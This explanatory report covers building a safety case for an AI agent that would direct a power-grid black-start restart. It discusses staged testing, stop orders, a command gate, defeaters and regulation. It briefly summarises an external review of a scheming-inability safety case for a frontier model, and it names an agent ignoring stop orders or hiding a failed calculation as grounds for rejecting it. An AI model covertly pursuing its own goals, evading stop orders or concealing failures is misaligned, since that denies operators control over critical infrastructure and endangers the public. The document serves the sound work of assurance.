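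According to Digital Substation, the Iberian expert panel wanted black-start tests to be mandatory every three years and after any significant change to voltage regulators or protection. The extra test is useful because installing a new regulator can immediately make the previous test obsolete. ENTSO-E's briefing on the panel's report lists black-start capability and testing among the subjects of the recommendations but gives no interval.

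Spain's competition regulator has since examined the restoration, inspecting nine hydroelectric plants and one distribution company. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator, in its report of 30 September 2026, called the restoration "swift and effective" but warned that the process had never been comprehensively tested. Some plants in the restoration plans were unavailable when needed, so operators had to use others. *La investigación del apagón de la CNMC* (Qué!, 2026) reports that the regulator also found outdated plans.

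An announced test can miss the problem of an unavailable plant because staff prepare the plant for the day. In a real blackout, the same plant may be out for maintenance. Evaluators could therefore declare a plant or route unavailable after the test begins and see whether the agent finds a safe alternative.

Test results for the plant, line and relays still apply in a restart as long as nobody changes the equipment. The test is weaker evidence of how the agent would handle a restart, because energising one line takes few decisions and the surrounding grid can restore supply if the test fails.

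### Dose escalation in medicine

Medical researchers also cannot rehearse the first use of a new drug in people. In a first-in-human trial, they give a few people a small dose and increase it only if the earlier doses caused no serious harm. In a common design for cancer drugs, three patients at first receive each dose. If none has a serious reaction, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the researchers increase it only if none of those three has a serious reaction. If two or more patients at the same dose have serious reactions, the researchers stop increasing the dose.

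With groups this small, a dose that seriously harms 1 patient in 5 has a 71 percent chance of passing, and one that seriously harms half of patients has a 17 percent chance.

The waiting time between patients also matters. In London in 2006, researchers gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had appeared safe in monkeys. They treated the volunteers about ten minutes apart, too soon to see how the first reacted before treating the others. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Researchers testing high-risk drugs now usually treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the next.

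Researchers introduce new devices in a similar way, starting with a few closely observed patients. The insulin agent could first make small changes to its dosing rule in hospital during the day, then overnight, and later at home. Evidence from each step applies to the next only while the patient's kidney function and medication stay about the same.

For the restart agent, the utility can adopt the waiting period and the stopping rule fixed in advance. The idea of a dose is harder to apply. Drug researchers usually assume that a larger dose is at least as dangerous as a smaller one, but a smaller step on a grid isn't always safer. A line with no load raises the voltage, and connecting some customers can bring it down. Reconnecting 5 MW to a strong grid also involves different physical conditions from a restart, so it doesn't count as a small dose of one.

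### Quiet months and a rare emergency

The agent could spend two years in these stages without encountering a blackout, and confidence bootstrapping can't make up for that. The method would support a next period with three times as many restarts as the record contains, which is still zero. If the assessor is 80 percent sure that the agent will never fail in a restart, the guaranteed confidence that the first restart will succeed is also 80 percent, however many voltage changes have gone well.

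A long record without failures can even reduce confidence in the agent. Salako and Muhammad repeated their analysis for an assessor who doubts that successive outcomes are independent. As the failure-free record grew, the guaranteed confidence first rose and then fell towards zero. A very long run of successes, such as a grid operating without a blackout, may only mean that easy conditions have persisted.

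The stages test some of the abilities that the agent needs in a restart. Staff can check every day whether it has read the grid correctly and whether its commands reach the right equipment. They can also give it unannounced stop orders. At one order a day, 299 stops without a failure would take about ten months and would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the agent fails to stop at most 1 percent of the time under the conditions tested.

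This evidence is most useful for rejecting an agent. One that misreads a breaker on an ordinary day, or continues after a stop order, shouldn't direct a restart. An agent that passes may still fail in a restart, because quiet operation is little evidence of what sequence it would choose in a blackout and almost none of how a weak island will respond. Stopping is also a different decision in a restart, because every delay uses up battery charge. Staff should therefore give some of the stop orders during black-start tests, when stopping has a downside.

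The utility can also divide the first real restart into stages. By 15:30 on the day of the Iberian blackout, eight separate islands were running in Spain, according to Power Peak Digest. A region with several self-starting plants could let the agent direct one island while human teams run the others. The region in the example has only one such plant, so the agent could begin with only the first line. Staff would compare the measured voltage and frequency with the predictions before allowing the next step, and take over if the two differed. These pauses would use battery time, so the utility has to count them toward the eight-hour limit for supplying the nuclear station.

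## Assembling the safety case and deciding

Before the agent directs its first live restart, somebody has to decide whether the evidence from the earlier work is enough. The usual way to organise that evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the claims, evidence and arguments that make up a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the gate blocks every command outside the planned routes". Evidence, such as a test log, establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The people writing a safety case break the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

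Safety cases often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a log shows that the gate blocked 10,000 forbidden commands in a sandbox. The log supports the claim about the control room only if the gate there has the same software and settings, and if the agent has no other way to operate a breaker.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recommends separating the argument about hazards from the argument for trusting the evidence. In its insulin pump example, the first argument has one claim each for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, while the quality of the test tools belongs in the second. Mixing the two tends to produce long documents in which readers lose sight of the hazards.

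Traditional safety cases assume that engineers specify a system's behaviour and then freeze its design. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of an AI model's capabilities only after training, and that a supplier may update the model outside the owner's control. The restart agent's safety case therefore covers a single version, and the utility needs a contract that bars the supplier from changing the model.

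Readers also have to check where a claim applies. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that takes instructions in ordinary language. It argues separately that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it carries out safe ones. A safety case for a restart agent needs both claims too. The main claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, comes with a note that the car drives in a simulator. A reader who missed the note could think the claim applied to real streets.

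### Recording and answering defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a step in a safety case might be false. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates reasons to believe that a claim is false (rebutting defeaters) from reasons to doubt the support for it (undercutting defeaters). A black-start test in which the voltage exceeds its limit rebuts the claim that the voltage stays within limits. If a faulty voltmeter showed the voltage within limits, the claim may still be true, but the test no longer supports it.

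*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from ten papers into seven categories. The table gives an example of each category for the restart agent.

| Category | The case holds unless... |
|---|---|
| Logic | the authors treat success with single commands as proof of success with whole restarts |
| Context | tired staff bypass the gate |
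| Validity of evidence | the simulator leaves out cold load pickup |
| Requirements | the eight-hour limit is too long for ageing batteries |
| Structure | the telephones and the remote monitoring run on one battery |
| Adversaries | an attacker caused the blackout and is falsifying measurements |
| Uncertainty | a weak island responds in a way that nobody has foreseen |

The last example is too vague to test, but leaving it out would suggest the list is complete. Gohar and colleagues also warn that fixed categories may make reviewers less imaginative.

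A later paper, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), complains that several published defeaters amount to "unless it doesn't work". It proposes a standard card that records which claim a defeater affects, who found it and how, what it assumes, when it occurs, how the developers respond, and what risk remains. Its main example is a drone that combines radar, camera images and radio position reports to detect other aircraft. The drone's safety case assumed that using several sensors would make detection more reliable, but when calibration was poor, combining them amplified their shared errors. The problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. The developers responded by keeping the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but some of the drones can't do this, so the card lists the defeater as still open.

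A card for the restart agent could cover wrong breaker positions in the database that the agent and the gate share. The utility responds by having field staff confirm positions along the route. Some risk remains because some substations are hard to reach in time. The defeater stays open until exercises show how many wrong positions the staff catch.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case supports its main claim only after the team has refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. For each doubt the utility accepts, it should record who accepted it and why. Otherwise "accepted" may just mean that nobody investigated. The number of closed defeaters is a poor measure of safety because a team can make a case look strong by answering many trivial defeaters and omitting a serious one, which Gohar and colleagues call defeater hacking.

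### The criticism that safety cases invite confirmation bias

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan. In the official review, quoted by Hawkins, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers the problem more general. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether it is or not. If their goal is to prove it safe, confirmation bias will lead them to focus on the evidence that it is. She concludes that certification should not rest on an argument for safety. In a mailing-list discussion, Leveson (2014) added that reviewers have the same bias as authors, and that regulation based on historical precedent would work better.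 A developer who has to follow a set process can't choose which evidence to show the regulator.

Haddon-Cave himself faulted only the aircraft's safety case, not the method. According to Hawkins, he found that the aircraft would have survived if the case had been prepared with proper skill and care. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against some objections but accept that confirmation bias is a credible one. Leveson's alternative is also hard to apply to a restart agent, because a regulator has no precedent from which to work out the right process.

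Supporters have tried to build disagreement into the method. Hawkins has safety case writers stop after each level of claims and look for reasons those claims might be false. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires a documented search for such reasons, called defeaters, and describes the countercase, a safety case for the opposite conclusion. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of engineers using defeaters to counter confirmation bias in work on real systems. These reports show that the method is practical, but not that it prevents accidents.

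Outside reviewers can also find problems that the authors missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind assumed that such harm would require the stealth of a highly skilled human. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. They also judged that the model's test results only weakly supported the claim about real use. In their view, behavioural tests of a model whose workings nobody can inspect are not enough for a high-stakes deployment.

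The review took six people about four person-months in total. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case for a deployment decision or only as research, so they may have held it to a stricter standard than its purpose required. For the restart agent the purpose is clear, and a similar review would cost far less than a second blackout. Its reviewers should write a countercase before they read the developer's own list of weaknesses. They might argue that a second collapse needs only a wrong breaker position, a gate that reads the same database and an operator too busy to telephone the substation.

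### The case for the restart agent

The main claim, from the second section, is that with 95 percent confidence, the agent fails in at most 1 restart in 100 under the stated conditions. The table divides this claim among the five links in the agent's action.

| Link | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the grid's state | The agent resolves missing or conflicting readings before it acts on them | Sandbox tests with false readings, and shadow operation | Measurements fail in a blackout much as they did in the tests |
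| Choosing the sequence | The sequence keeps each island stable and meets the eight-hour limit | Simulated restarts, searches for failures and comparison with human teams | The simulations include the dangerous starting conditions |
| Issuing commands | Only permitted commands reach the equipment | Proofs about the software, and tests of the gate on real equipment | Every command passes through the gate, and the gate's records are right |
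| Physical response | Voltage and frequency stay within their limits | A grid model, and a black-start test of one plant and one line | The model omits nothing important about a weak island |
| Recovery from error | The agent stops, and it or the staff restore a safe state | Injected faults, stop orders and practice takeovers | Someone notices the error while the batteries still have charge |

The evidence is strongest for issuing commands and weakest for the physical response. The black-start test supports the claim for the first line, but nothing comparable exists for a large island or for joining two islands.

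### How shared records change the result

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful sequence in 2 percent of restarts, and the gate fails to stop 5 percent of those sequences, even counting the agent's repeated attempts. If the two failures are independent, a harmful sequence reaches the equipment in

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent of restarts.

Now suppose half of the agent's harmful sequences come from wrong records that the gate also uses, and the gate misses all of these. It still misses 5 percent of the rest, so the result is

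0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0105, or 1.05 percent.

This is more than ten times the first result, and it exceeds the 1 percent limit by itself. The agent still errs in 2 percent of restarts, and the gate still misses only 5 percent of the errors that don't involve shared records. Separate tests of the agent and the gate could therefore produce the same figures in both situations. To detect the difference, evaluators have to put wrong records into the database and test the agent and the gate together.

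The calculation also shows that catching the harmful sequences caused by shared records would help most. If field staff caught 80 percent of them, the result would fall from 1.05 to 0.25 percent. Halving the gate's 5 percent miss rate instead would lower it only to 1.025 percent.

The 2 percent and 5 percent figures need evidence of their own. To have 95 percent confidence that both hold, the assessor could require 97.5 percent confidence in each. That would take 183 simulated restarts without a harmful proposal, and 72 harmful sequences, all stopped by the gate. Both counts are feasible, but the tests would support the figures only under similar conditions.

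### Responses outside the model

Restarts can also fail for reasons other than harmful sequences. Suppose that in another 0.2 percent of restarts, the agent misses the eight-hour limit or staff have to take over for some other reason. A further term, u, is the probability that the grid responds in a way the model doesn't include and the restart fails as a result. Adding the terms gives an upper limit on the total probability of failure, even if the failures are related.

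| Cause of failure | Independent failures | Shared records |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful sequence gets past the gate | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| The agent is too slow, or staff take over | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| The grid responds in a way outside the model | u | u |
| **Upper limit on the total** | **0.3% + u** | **1.25% + u** |

None of the evidence sets a useful limit on u. The simulated restarts, the searches and the proofs about voltage all rely on the same model, so they can't detect what it omits. Sandbox tests, small live actions and restarts in other countries don't reproduce a weak island in this region. Ten black-start tests without a surprise would only show that the probability of one in the tested step is below 26 percent, and they wouldn't cover later steps. The region has no restarts on record, so the zero-failure formula doesn't rule out any value of u.

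An engineer could still estimate u. If the failures are independent, an estimate of 0.5 percent gives a total of 0.8 percent, which meets the claim, but an estimate of 5 percent gives 5.3 percent, which doesn't. The decision would depend on a number nobody has measured. The safety case should present the estimate as a judgement, name the person who made it and show the result for other plausible values.

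The utility can reduce the consequences of a surprise more than its probability. If the first line trips, the region loses an island that supplies almost no customers, but it could lose most of what it has restored if two large islands collapse as they join.

### Four possible decisions

The utility can approve the agent for the whole restart, approve it for narrower actions, use it only for advice, or reject it. If the utility rejects the agent, a human team will do the work under pressure, probably for the first time.

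| Decision | What the agent does | Compared with the human team alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Directs the whole restart | It could save hours, but a surprise could undo the restart before staff understand what happened |
| Approve narrower actions | Clears the planned route and energises the first line, with a check after each step | It saves less time, and staff have to take over an island that they did not build |
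| Advice only | Proposes steps and points out conflicting readings | Staff keep control, but checking the advice takes time and they may accept bad advice |
| Refuse | Nothing | No new kinds of failure, but no help with the team's own errors and delays |

An invented example shows how much speed could matter. Suppose the human team needs 12 hours and fails in 10 percent of restarts, the agent needs 9 hours, and a failure adds 15 hours for either. The human team averages 12 + 0.1 × 15 = 13.5 hours. The agent would do worse on average only if it failed in more than 30 percent of restarts. If a failure added 60 hours because substation batteries ran out, that threshold would fall to 15 percent.

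By this comparison, the 1 percent limit looks far too strict, and an agent that misses it might still be better than the alternative. But the assessor can't show that the agent meets the looser limit either. It would take nine restarts without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the agent fails in less than 30 percent of them. The human team's 10 percent is also a guess. The agent and the team would face the same unmodelled physics, so the comparison depends heavily on which would recover better from a surprise, and nobody has evidence about that from a real restart.

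Before a blackout, a black-start test and an outside review are worth a year's delay because waiting adds little expected outage time. If the region has one blackout every 25 years, the chance of one in the next year is about 4 percent. In the example with a 15-hour penalty, even an agent that never failed would save 4.5 hours per blackout. A year's delay would therefore add at most 0.04 × 4.5 = 0.18 hours of outage on average, or about 11 minutes.

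On these figures, the utility shouldn't approve the agent for the whole restart. With shared records, the total exceeds the limit even if u is zero, and without them the result still depends on a guess. If the agent has passed its sandbox tests and directed successful black-start tests, the evidence can support letting it clear the route and energise the first line. It could advise on the later steps, provided exercises show that staff catch most of its bad advice. If the agent has ignored a stop order or hidden a failed calculation, the utility should not let it control any equipment.

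The utility should write the decision into its restoration plan. Otherwise, a team whose islands have collapsed twice may hand control to the agent because the agent's plan sounds convincing. If the utility wants to allow a handover in such an emergency, it needs a separate claim, since the original does not cover a half-restored grid with low batteries.

### Who has to accept the case

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses of AI, and the Act's annex names road traffic and the supply of electricity. A restart agent would probably count as a safety component, because its failure could endanger people. This is open to some dispute, because a recital in the Act describes these components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function.

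The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply. A 2026 amendment set them to take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline was updated in October 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the first date is a 16-month delay, but that the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight are unchanged. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mainly gave Brussels more time.

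Developers who follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with its AI Act. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management. The Act doesn't require a safety case by name, but the technical documentation it requires would include much of the same material. Developers generally assess their own compliance for infrastructure uses, so a utility that wants an outside review has to arrange it.

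In North America, NERC's reliability standards focus on the restoration plan and the people who carry it out. EOP-005, which covers restoration from black-start plants, requires a transmission operator to get its reliability coordinator's approval for the plan. The operator must also verify at least every five years that the plan works, using real events, simulations or tests, and test each black-start plant at least every three years. PER-003 requires certified human operators in real-time control positions. Neither standard provides a way to certify an AI agent as an operator. A utility would therefore have to present the agent as a tool that certified staff use, and show the coordinator that the plan still works if the agent fails.

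Medical regulators have more experience with safety cases. The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommends that manufacturers submit one, and *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) noted that device certification increasingly required them. The FDA also lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices seek advance approval for specified software changes and the tests each change must pass. Such approval could cover a planned adjustment to the insulin agent's dosing rule, but it would not cover an unannounced update to the underlying language model or supply the missing evidence about a transplant patient with failing kidneys.
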